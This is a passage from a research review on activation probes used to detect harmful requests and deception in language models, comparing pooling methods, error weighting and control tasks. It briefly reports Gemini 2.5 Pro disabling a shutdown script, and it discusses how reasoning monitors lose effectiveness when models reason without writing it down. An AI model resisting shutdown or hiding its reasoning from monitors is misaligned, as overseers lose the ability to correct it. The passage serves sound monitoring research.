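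But the linear probe succeeded partly because sparse autoencoders had exposed flaws in the data. In an early version of the data, one of the most useful autoencoder features responded to question marks, because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods can expose such flaws about as well. They too call for tests on practical tasks against strong baselines.

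In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) made the lesson a policy for Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and now ties its projects to "proxy tasks", which give measurable feedback on progress towards a larger goal. The researchers use a task only if success at it would convince them that they had moved closer to that goal. By this standard, they think they wasted much of 2024 on making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because nobody could tell how much a given improvement mattered.

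They also advise researchers to try the simplest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations.

This policy is broader than the detection view, because a proxy task can also test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to uncover a goal hidden in a model. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important discoveries, and members of their team disagree about how much of it to do. They argue only that the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most. They also report that Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, finds objective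 tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful while looking for one.

Lindsey's team has since moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, and now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors that read a model's written reasoning may be becoming less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that methods that inspect activations have become more urgent.

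Probes may have an advantage besides using less compute. In the high-stakes study, the evidence was in the text, so a good enough reader could match any probe. McKenzie and colleagues left open whether some dangerous states are visible only in the activations. If a model plans something harmful without writing it down, a monitor that reads only text cannot detect the plan until the model acts. Lindsey's team also investigates misbehaviour after the fact, often to learn what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The team cannot learn that from an error rate, so it still needs to know what activations mean.

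The main objection to the detection view is that error rates hold only for the data they were measured on. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark but miss real strategic deception.

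## How probes changed once low error became the aim

Researchers who judge a probe only by its errors can make any change that reduces those errors. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach with probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model accepts prompts of about a million tokens, so a harmful request may take up a few lines among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code. Much of their work went into finding such requests.

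The probes used activations from a single layer halfway through the model. The training data consisted of 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 conversations that turn harmful over several messages. It excluded long prompts because their activations would not fit in memory. The test data did include long prompts, made by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. Of the long attacks, 1,711 were removed because their harmful request also occurred in the training data, which left 436.

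### Three ways to combine tokens

The simplest probe gives every token a linear score and averages the scores:

score = (1/*n*) Σ_j *w* · *h*_j

Here *h*_j is the activation vector of token *j*, and *n* is the number of tokens.

The attention probe first passes each *h*_j through a neural network with two layers of 100 units to produce a vector *y*_j. It then takes a weighted average of the tokens' values over the whole prompt, as in the high-stakes study, using *θ*_v to compute each token's value and *θ*_q to compute its weight.

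The rolling-window attention probe calculates the same weighted average over ten consecutive tokens at a time and keeps the highest result:

score = max_t [ Σ_(j=t−9…t) e^(*θ*_q · *y*_j) (*θ*_v · *y*_j) / Σ_(j=t−9…t) e^(*θ*_q · *y*_j) ]

This formula describes one "head", a pair of vectors *θ*_q and *θ*_v. The rolling-window probe has ten heads by default. It adds attention to a design from McKenzie and colleagues, who averaged linear scores over each window and took the highest average.

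An invented example shows why averaging can miss a short harmful request. Suppose each of the request's 100 tokens has a value of 4, each harmless token has a value of −1, and the probe flags any prompt that scores above 0. The attention probe gives each token in the request a weight of e⁵, or about 148, and each harmless token a weight of 1.

| Probe | Request with 100 harmless tokens | Request with 900,000 harmless tokens |
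|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.50 | −1.00 |
| Attention | 3.97 | −0.92 |
| Rolling-window attention | 4.00 | 4.00 |

In the long prompt, the harmless tokens outnumber the request's tokens by 9,000 to 1. Each request token has 148 times the weight of a harmless one, but the request still gets only 1.6% of the total weight. The rolling-window probe has at least one window entirely inside the request, however long the prompt is.

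Taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, because any stretch of tokens can trigger the probe. If ten harmless tokens in a row have a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above 0, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens, which contains 90,000 separate stretches of ten, has about a 9% chance of triggering the probe. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.01%.

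### Errors on long prompts

Both problems appear in the results. The last column is a weighted average of the errors on all nine test sets, and all figures are percentages.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.13 | 0.5 | 6.18 |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 8.63 |
| Attention probe | 87.88 | 0.0 | 3.53 |
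| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34 | 1.17 | 2.38 |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.03 | 1.23 | 2.64 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.41 | 0.2 | 3.71 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42 | 0.2 | 2.21 |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 0.7 | 2.04 |

The two linear probes differ only in how they combine the token scores. The first takes a plain average. For the second, Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on plain averages but used the highest value of a moving average at test time, a method from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic. This cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%. The token scores must therefore have responded to the harmful requests, and the plain average hid that response. But the second probe also flagged 75.41% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity.

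Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of its problem, but took 22 times as much compute. The rolling-window probe came close to the same error without any long training prompts, and the researchers chose it for their further experiments.

Language models that read the text can also miss a short request, as the 55.41% for Flash Lite suggests. *LongGuard* (2026) examines this failure in models built to screen text for unsafe content. As the harmless text grows, it takes up more of the model's attention, leaving less for the unsafe passage.

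No detector did best on every test set. The selected probe missed 2.41% of a set of existing jailbreaks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.74%. But on automatically generated attacks, the probe missed 42.46% and Flash missed 20.65%.

Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the rolling-window probe, which takes the highest single token per head at test time, "outperforms all LLMs". But in their main results, its weighted error is 2.50%, which is lower than Flash Lite's but not Flash's or Pro's. The fourth version of their paper still contains both the sentence and the conflicting figures. The sentence may date from an earlier way of weighting the errors, under which some probes did have the lowest error.

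### Deciding which errors matter

The weighted error combines three averages:

weighted error = (50*B* + 5*M* + 2*H*) / 57

*B* is the false positive rate on ordinary harmless prompts, *M* is the miss rate on attacks, and *H* is the false positive rate on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a past security breach. The paper's formula could also mean that each test set gets its own weight, but the reported figures fit only if the weights apply to the three averages. For the selected probe, *B* is 0.97%, *M* is 16.55% and *H* is 9.10%, which gives 2.62%. This matches the reported 2.64% apart from rounding.

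Attacks are rare in real use, so even a low false positive rate on ordinary prompts would produce many more false alarms than correct flags. *B* therefore has the largest weight. The researchers accept occasional false alarms on prompts about cybersecurity.

These weights strongly affect which probe looks best. The attention probe misses 85 more of every 100 long attacks than the rolling-window probe, but since long attacks are one of five attack sets, this adds only 1.5 percentage points to the weighted error. Flagging another 1.7 of every 100 ordinary prompts would add the same amount.

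Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the resulting thresholds let through too many attacks. With the earlier weights, two rolling-window probes had errors of 0.87% and 0.88%, lower than Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The plain attention probe tied with Pro at 0.94% but missed 92.21% of long attacks. An operator who expects long prompts should therefore look at the separate error rates as well as the total.

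The probes also had an advantage in both comparisons because the researchers could choose a new threshold for each set of weights. The prompted language models gave only a verdict, so their error rates stayed the same.

The encoding studies use no such weighting, because whether ELMo's first layer represents parts of speech does not depend on how much a false alarm matters.

### Picking seeds and searching for designs

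A probe with a hidden layer can learn different weights depending on the random seed that sets its starting point. This is a nuisance in an encoding study. Voita and Titov found that the seed could determine which of ELMo's layers gave the higher probe accuracy. Kramár and colleagues instead used the variation by training each design with 100 seeds and keeping the probe with the lowest weighted error on validation data.

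This lowered the test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, although the typical gain was only 0.3 points and one design got slightly worse. The seed hardly affected the linear probe with a plain average, whose error fell from 6.4% to 6.2%, as one would expect when the training problem is convex. The design mattered far more than the seed. With median seeds, errors ranged from 2.7% for the best design to more than 8% for the worst.

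Picking the best seed is legitimate for a detector, because the operator will run that particular probe and the test data played no part in the choice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses another method from McKenzie and colleagues, training the probe with three seeds and averaging the scores. This reduces the influence of luck.

Kramár and colleagues also automated the search for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, the system tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at probes that take the maximum over tokens. The final probe also uses the minimum and has gates that control how much each feature contributes.

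During the search, the error fell to about half that of the attention probe. In the main results the improvement was smaller, from 3.53% to 2.53%. The researchers believe that some of the apparent progress came from seeds that happened to suit the validation data. The search also scored candidates partly on long attacks, so its designs had an advantage on long prompts even though their weights were not trained on any.

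The final AlphaEvolve probe and the selected probe are about equally good. In simulations that repeated the whole selection with new seeds, the selected probe beat the AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time and the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time.

Hewitt and Liang would have objected to searching thousands of probe designs in an encoding study, because the chosen probe may itself have learned much of the task. This is acceptable in a detector, since the aim is low error.

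A detector must also run quickly. An attention probe might seem to require a new calculation over the whole prompt each time a token arrives. Kramár and colleagues show that it needs only two stored numbers per head, the current weighted average and the logarithm of the total weight. When a new token arrives with value *v*, the average *A* changes to

*A* + *β*(*v* − *A*)

where *β* is the new token's share of the total weight. The rolling-window probe needs only the last ten tokens and the highest score so far.

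### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

An operator does not have to choose between a probe and a language model. In a cascade, the probe scores every prompt and there are two thresholds:

- If the score is at or below the lower threshold, the system treats the prompt as harmless.
- If the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
- If the score is in between, a prompted language model decides.

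To set the thresholds, the researchers start with every prompt assigned to the language model, then reassign prompts to the probe from the lowest and highest scores inward. At each step, they choose the end where the reassignment adds the least error per language model call avoided. Sometimes the error falls because the probe is right about a prompt that the language model gets wrong.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. They give the share of prompts that the lowest-error cascade sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The saving is large either way, but the gain in accuracy is less certain because the error bars overlap and they plotted the cascades after trying different thresholds on the test data.

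Anthropic had also found earlier that probes work well as the first stage of a two-stage classifier, and McKenzie and colleagues had found that a cascade did better than either of its parts. Josh Engels, who worked on the Gemini probes, took a similar view in a discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, saying that he would use a language model for most classification and listing low cost among the reasons to prefer a probe.

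### The best pooling depends on the task

The rolling window helped because the test prompts were much longer than the training prompts. Kramár and colleagues also compared their designs with Gemma 2 9B on public datasets about topics such as ethics and news, where the test data resembled the training data. The plain attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 on these datasets, and the rolling-window probe had 0.979.

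Other studies favour other ways of pooling across tokens. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), which uses probes to estimate a model's uncertainty, found that averaging over the response tokens held up best on new data. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), taking the maximum was worse than using the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. That study trained its probes on the last token, so the result may reflect a mismatch between training and testing. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) let a safety classifier learn which tokens and layers to use. On data from another source, its F1 was 64.81, against 53.33 with fixed pooling.

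He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, object to methods that let a few tokens dominate the score. An expert's harmless question can contain the same technical terms as a dangerous one, and a single term may set off the probe. Their probe averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens, then takes the mean of the eight highest windows. Training also penalizes uneven scores in harmless texts. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the true-positive rate by about 36% relative to earlier probes that score text as it arrives. On McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, where texts are about a tenth as long, the gains were small and some other probes did slightly better.

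By November 2026, probes had become larger and could carry information across a whole conversation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built for its model Beam. The probe is a recurrent network that updates 128 stored numbers at every token, so a score can depend on much earlier messages. It has about 350,000 parameters, roughly 68 times as many as a linear probe on the same vectors. The researchers chose it after comparing six designs and 648 combinations of settings.

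Conversations between users and AI agents were divided into passages, and each passage was labelled. Thresholds were set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data. In the test data, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model prompted for the task, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. On single requests from another source, the language models did better than the probe at low false positive rates.

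The recurrent probe's extra capacity helped only with enough data. With 10,000 labelled passages, it did about as well as a small network that scores each token separately, but with about a million it was clearly better at finding the harmful passages. Alfano and colleagues take this as a reason to collect more data.

### What the errors reveal about Gemini

The results for Google's probes support the modest claim that activations in Gemini's middle layer encode information about harmful requests, in a form that a small network can learn to use from about 3,000 examples. But the text of the prompt contains that information too. Kramár and colleagues did not test their probes on a copy of Gemini with random weights or on fixed word vectors, so they cannot tell how much Gemini's training made harmful requests easier to detect. They also did not test whether Gemini uses this information when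 it answers.

A high miss rate is even weaker evidence about the model. The linear probe with a plain average missed almost every harmful request in a long prompt, but other probes on the same layer caught nearly all of them.

Pooling also makes it unclear which vectors a claim is about. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that combining tokens "recovers signal that no single position retains". A good score from a pooled probe therefore does not show that any one vector represents the whole prompt as harmful.

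The linear probe's high error also does not show that Gemini represents harmful intent nonlinearly. On the public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while a logistic regression from Kantamneni and colleagues reached 0.95 on the same data. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

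## Whether a detector still needs control tasks

Hewitt and Liang argue that a probe's accuracy depends on the probe's own capacity to learn a task as well as on what the representation encodes. That capacity may account for much of the low error of the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini, but an operator only needs the probe to classify accurately. For a detector, older controls such as control tasks are worth running only if they reveal errors that an ordinary test would miss.

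### Which controls the detection studies kept

The table lists the main controls from the encoding literature and compares them with the main experiments of the high-stakes and Gemini studies.

| Control | Question it answers | High-stakes study | Gemini study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-model baseline | Did training the model make the label easier to read? | No | No |
| Control task | Can the probe score well by memorising inputs that recur? | No, tests on outside datasets instead | No, separate prompts and shifted test sets instead |
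| Capacity limit or description length | How much of the work does the probe do? | No, but scores for several amounts of training data | No, choice of design by error |
| Control function | What do the activations add to the words alone? | No, a classifier that counts words instead | No |
| Control dataset | Does the model encode a property that its own training task makes useless? | No | No |
| Intervention | Does the model use the information? | No, edits to the prompt instead | No |

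McKenzie and colleagues used methods similar to some of these controls. Their word-count classifier, like a control function, shows how well a classifier can do with a simpler input than the activations. They also measured AUROC after training on different amounts of data, to see how many examples each probe design needs. The plain-average probe did best with few examples, and the attention probe overtook it with more. An online code converts the same kind of learning curve into a number of bits. They also deleted the word "emergency" from a prompt to see how the probe's output changed, whereas an intervention in the older sense changes the activations to see how the model's output changes.

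The skyline, Belinkov's term for an upper bound on what a probe could achieve, is an older comparison that has become more important. Some early researchers estimated it by training a separate model to predict the label without restricting that model to frozen activations. McKenzie and colleagues' fine-tuned language models serve the same purpose. Encoding studies used the skyline to put a probe's score in context, but in a detection study the probe has to either outperform it or use less compute.

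### Control datasets

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) asked whether a model encodes only the properties it needs. They tested this by controlling the model's training data rather than the probe's.

Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense. Tense never varies in this control dataset, so it cannot help a model choose an answer. They trained some models on these pairs and others on an equally large sample of the original pairs, then used probes to tell past from present tense.

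The probes did about equally well on both kinds of model. With one architecture, accuracy was 82.8% for the model trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes' training and test sentences had different main verbs, so memorised verbs cannot explain the scores. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started from random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 63% and 64% but was again nearly the same for both kinds of training.

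The control was imperfect because the automatic tense labels matched those in the probing data only 89% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted an irrelevant "c" into half the strings at random. Probes still identified which strings contained a "c" with accuracy well above chance.

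Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy cannot show which information a model relies on. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses probes to explain how a model does its task. An operator may benefit, however, because a probe can pick up a sign of danger that the model encodes but never uses. The operator cannot count on a model keeping unused information, since in the artificial task, models with smaller representations kept less of the irrelevant information.

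### Random labels with and without structure

Researchers sometimes describe a control task simply as one with random labels. Barez and colleagues, for example, write that it "assigns random labels to inputs". *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes models for geographical knowledge such as which countries share a border, creates its control by randomly permuting the correct answers. Hewitt and Liang also assign labels at random, but they give every occurrence of a word the same label. This rule determines whether a control task adds anything to an ordinary test set.

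If a researcher shuffles the labels example by example, even a large probe should score only at chance on held-out examples, so subtracting that score from the real one only subtracts chance. A probe that only memorises examples will also fail on held-out examples with real labels, so an ordinary test already detects this.

Hewitt and Liang's control labels carry over to the test data because words recur. The highest accuracy a probe can expect on them is

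ceiling = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *c*

where *r* is the share of test words that also occur in the training data and *c* is the accuracy of guessing. If *r* is 0.95 and *c* is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.955. Memorising raises the test score here, so the test set cannot expose it.

Whole prompts seldom recur in safety data, but many of their features do, such as the template, topic, source dataset or position in a text. When a feature occurs in both the training and the test data, a probe can memorise which label usually goes with it. Belinkov's doubt about applying control tasks to whole sentences still matters here, because a sentence has no obvious equivalent of a word type and the researcher has to choose one.

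### A control task for prompt templates

Suppose a dataset for detecting break-in requests contains many prompts from each of four templates. A researcher tosses a coin for each template and gives all its prompts the resulting control label. Two of the templates get the label "harmful."

| Template | Share that is really harmful | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| Write a story in which a hacker … | 90% | Harmful |
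| Ignore your rules and … | 90% | Harmless |
| For my security course, explain … | 10% | Harmful |
| Summarise this article about … | 10% | Harmless |

The researcher then splits the prompts at random, so all four templates occur in both the training and the test data. If the activations encode only the template, a probe predicts each template's more common label and gets 90% of the real labels right. It gets 100% of the control labels right, so its selectivity is −10 points. If the activations encode only whether the request is harmful, the probe gets 100% of the real labels right but 50% of the control labels, because half the harmful prompts and half the harmless ones have the control label "harmful". Its selectivity is then +50 points.

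Real activations probably contain information about both the template and the request. A capable probe could then get 100% on both tasks, and the researcher could not tell from the resulting selectivity of 0 whether the probe had used the template or the request to predict the real labels. The control score also depends on the activations, as Li and colleagues found with words.

A better control for this question is to shuffle the real labels among the prompts of each template, separately in the training and test data, so that each template keeps its share of harmful prompts. A probe can then get 90% right just by learning those shares. If it also gets 90% on the real labels, it has learned nothing beyond the template. If it gets 100%, the extra 10 points come from telling harmful requests from harmless ones within a template.

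The simplest remedy is to keep some templates out of the training data and test on those. A classifier can't predict the coin toss for a template it hasn't seen, so the control score falls to chance and the control task becomes unnecessary. The real score then measures only what carries over to new templates, though the test data may still share topics or source datasets with the training data.

Both detection studies took steps of this kind. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o match the style, tone and approximate length of the two messages in each pair. They also trained probes on one language, length, tone or style and tested them on the others, and found no significant effect on accuracy. In the Gemini study, no prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The everyday harmless prompts for training came from one Google product and those for testing from another.

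In the Gemini tests, the probe's low miss rate on existing jailbreaks does not show that it detected the harmful request rather than the template around it. That test set contains only attacks, and none of the harmless test sets puts ordinary requests into the same jailbreaks, so a probe that flagged any prompt of such an odd form would do well. The probe could not have memorised these jailbreaks, because they were absent from its training data, and an operator may not mind if it flags a harmless request inside one.

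### Position as the recurring feature

A researcher cannot always hold out the feature that recurs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) could not hold out positions in a text. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reason in writing about questions from 25 tasks, and saved the activations at every token. They then inserted each saved vector into a run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the vector "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They trained a linear probe to predict this label from the vector.

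They tested each probe on questions that were absent from its training data. But every chain of reasoning has a first token, a tenth and a fiftieth, and vectors from early positions recover the answer more often. A probe could therefore do well by estimating the position. They built two control tasks to measure this:

- The origin control gives all the vectors at one position the same random label.
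- The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the vectors at one position, so each position keeps its success rate.

They defined selectivity as a difference in AUROC instead of accuracy. This suits their data because random scores have an AUROC of 0.5 regardless of the share of recovering vectors, which ranges from 4% to 56% across tasks and models.

For Llama, the mean AUROC was 0.836 with the real labels and 0.552 with the within-position control, a selectivity of 0.284. For Qwen, the selectivity was 0.263. A probe that learned only the success rate of each position would therefore have ranked the vectors little better than chance. The origin control gave lower selectivities, 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen. The mean AUROCs on this control were about 0.6. A probe that recognised positions exactly would have scored close to 1, so the linear probes recognised positions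 only roughly.

Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but for Qwen on questions about causal judgement it was only 0.042, with an AUROC of only 0.524. Mehrafarin and Konstas use their result to claim that the model encodes the two kinds of vector differently. Someone who wanted to detect recovering vectors would have the same reason to check for position, unless position was an acceptable way to find them.

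### Shuffled labels as a test of luck

Shuffling labels example by example can show how well a probe would score by luck, which matters when data is scarce or when a researcher has tried many layers and reports the best. It doesn't help detect whether the probe has memorised templates or positions.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, had only 100 examples, all prompts with a mild conflict of values, such as a request for a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification on 42 of them instead of answering. The probe had to predict this from the 8,192 numbers in the vector at the last token of the prompt. With so many inputs and so few examples, a linear probe can fit the training data perfectly whatever the labels are.

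Jalal-Kamali used cross-validation and then a permutation test, which repeats the entire procedure with shuffled labels, here 200 times per layer. The *p*-value is

*p* = (*k* + 1) / (*m* + 1)

where *m* is the number of shuffles and *k* is the number that score at least as well as the real labels. From layer 16 onward, none of them did, so *p* was 1/201, or about 0.005. The best layer had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.866.

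The permutation test rules out luck, but the probe might still have relied on information in the prompts alone. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, and it reached 0.72. This baseline resembles the random-model control, except that the comparison model is trained. The result suggests that much of the signal is ambiguity in the prompt, which any competent model would represent. Jalal-Kamali concedes that some of the remaining 14 points may come from the larger model representing the prompt in more detail.

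Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, decided before the experiment which checks a probe had to pass. Their probes read a model's state at the end of a question and predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree with one another. They ran this for five models and six sets of questions. A combination of model and question set counted only if the probe met all these conditions:

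- At some layer, its AUROC was at least 0.65.
- It beat the results from 20 shuffles of the labels.
- It beat a classifier that saw only the words of the question, weighted by how rare they are (a method called TF-IDF).
- A probe on the last token's initial vector, computed before the model had processed the question, scored within 0.10 of chance.

The last condition guards against leaks, since that vector contains no information about the question. The researchers dropped one combination because it failed this condition, with an AUROC of 0.634.

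In a follow-up with 21 depths instead of five, 24 combinations passed, but in 12 of them the probe did not beat the word classifier at the first layer where the probe worked. One combination that had failed with five depths passed with 21, although its AUROC on the test data was 0.33. It had only 16 examples for the checks and 12 for the final test, and Ghosh and colleagues advise readers to treat it as noise. When a probe needs to pass at only one layer, trying more layers gives it more chances, so fixing the checks in advance does not make up for a lack of data.

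### Interventions and their own controls

Jalal-Kamali also brought back the intervention. The direction was the model's average activation vector for prompts that led to a clarification request, minus the average for the other prompts. Pushing the activations along this direction raised the rate of clarification requests on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%, and pushing the opposite way lowered it to 0%. Removing the direction at every layer cut the number of clarification requests from 21 to 9, while removing a random direction left 19.

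Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, warns against concluding that a model needs some information from an experiment that removes the direction a probe uses to read it. In small networks trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, Jiang removed that direction and then trained a new probe on what was left. In one network, probe accuracy was 98.7% before the removal and 98.8% after it, because the same information was available along other directions.

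Jiang instead removes directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task this way, but less than 3% when random directions were removed. By this standard, the experiment on Llama shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to one direction, but not that it needs the information the probe found, because a new probe might still find that information after the direction is removed.

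An operator needs neither conclusion. A detector that only flags text just has to pick up a signal that reliably accompanies the danger, whether or not the model uses that signal.

### The case for leaving control tasks out

An operator who chooses a detector by selectivity could end up with a worse one. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were the most selective, but in the Gemini study the linear probe with a plain average had more than twice the weighted error of the probe chosen in that study.

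Memorising can even be useful. If attackers copy published jailbreaks from one another, a probe that has memorised the common templates will catch many real attacks. A control task built on templates would penalise the probe for this. The operator needs to know how well the probe performs on both seen and new templates, and can measure this by holding some templates out of training.

This argument is strong when researchers can separate the training and test data by every feature that matters. It is weaker for a feature such as position, which occurs in every text. For those features, a control like Mehrafarin and Konstas's is the better check. A detector trained on 100 examples also needs a permutation test as much as any encoding study does.

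Holding out data works only for features that someone has recorded. A researcher who does not know that most of the harmful prompts came from one website cannot keep that website out of the training data. A control task would not help either, since the researcher has to choose which feature gets the random labels.

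## Whether it matters which cue a probe reads

A probe trained on harmful prompts from one website may learn to recognise the website's style instead of harmful requests. The style is then a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the property of interest. The probe might still catch many harmful requests, but it would have low construct validity, meaning that its score would be a poor measure of the property it is named after.

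To test construct validity, researchers look for cases where the cue or the property is present without the other. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, did this for two existing deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They had the model write false statements that would fool nobody. In one test it played a game of "wrong answers only", and in another it recited a student's made-up excuse as an actor rehearsing a scene. On these tests and on sarcasm, both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the honest responses as deceptive. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line, so a false statement alone was not enough to trigger them. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% of the responses and the other 4%, so the two evidently respond to different cues, although both are called deception probes.

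### Why a probe may use a cue it does not need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a spurious cue even when the property alone would give 100% accuracy.

Their proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. Suppose a representation has only two features, one for how harmful a request is and one for how alarming its words are. A positive score means "harmful". The last two columns give each text's distance from the boundary, first for a probe that uses only the harm feature and then for one that weights both features equally.

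| Text | Harmful? | Harm feature | Alarm feature | Distance, harm only | Distance, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | Yes | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| C | No | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| D | No | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify all four texts correctly. But the nearest text is 1 away from the first boundary and 1.41 away from the second, so max-margin training produces the second. If a new harmful request is worded mildly, with a harm feature of 1 and an alarm feature of −2, the first probe scores it 1 and flags it. The second scores it (1 − 2)/√2, or about −0.71, and misses it.

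The alarm feature is misleading for texts B and D. Kumar and colleagues' lemma shows that a probe will still give a cue some weight if the cue separates the examples nearest the boundary, here A and C. Logistic regression approaches the same boundary if the classes are separable and training continues indefinitely. Perfect accuracy on the training data is therefore no evidence that a probe ignores a cue. The lemma does not give the size of the weight, so it cannot show that a cue causes a particular probe's mistakes.

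Kumar and colleagues also propose a way to measure the damage. It uses only texts where the cue points to the wrong answer:

spuriousness = |1 − *a* / *a*\*|

Here *a* is the probe's accuracy on those texts, and *a*\* is the accuracy of a clean probe, trained on texts that all have the same value of the cue. If the clean probe gets 90% right and the ordinary one 60%, the spuriousness is 0.33. Researchers can calculate it only for a cue they already suspect and have labels for.

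### The phrasing of harmful requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) suspected that probes for harmful prompts rely on two cues, the phrasing of a request and alarming words. They tested seven models with 4 billion to 72 billion parameters. Their probe was a support-vector machine applied to the last token's vector at the last layer.

Each probe was trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one, and its accuracy was above 98% on further prompts from the same two datasets. The probes were then tested on prompts from other datasets and on altered prompts. In one test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these "cleaned" prompts to remove the original phrasing too.

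Wang and colleagues report accuracy, but every set in the table contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so the results are easier to compare as the share of prompts the probes flagged. The ranges cover different models and training sets.

| Test prompts | Harmful? | Flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and AdvBench, absent from training | Yes | 0–43 |
| Dolly, absent from training | No | 5–21 |
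| Cleaned prompts | No | 63–92 |
| Cleaned prompts, paraphrased | No | 0–17 |
| XSTest prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process" | No | 40–80 |

The third and fourth rows are the best evidence for Wang and colleagues' view. The prompts in both rows are harmless and differ mainly in phrasing, yet the probes flagged most of those in the third row and few of those in the fourth. The result also held for logistic regression and a small neural network.

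These tests do not show that the probes ignored harmful content. Wang and colleagues did not report testing the probes on harmful requests that GPT-4o had paraphrased in the same way. If the probes still flagged those requests, they would be using content as well as phrasing. GPT-4o's paraphrases might also resemble the harmless training data in ways other than their phrasing.

Wang and colleagues conclude that reliance on superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm", but their results may instead reflect how they trained these particular probes. When they asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on both harmful and harmless datasets. The models could therefore compute the distinction, and a probe trained on other data, or on activations from another position, might detect it.

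### What a word-counting model can show

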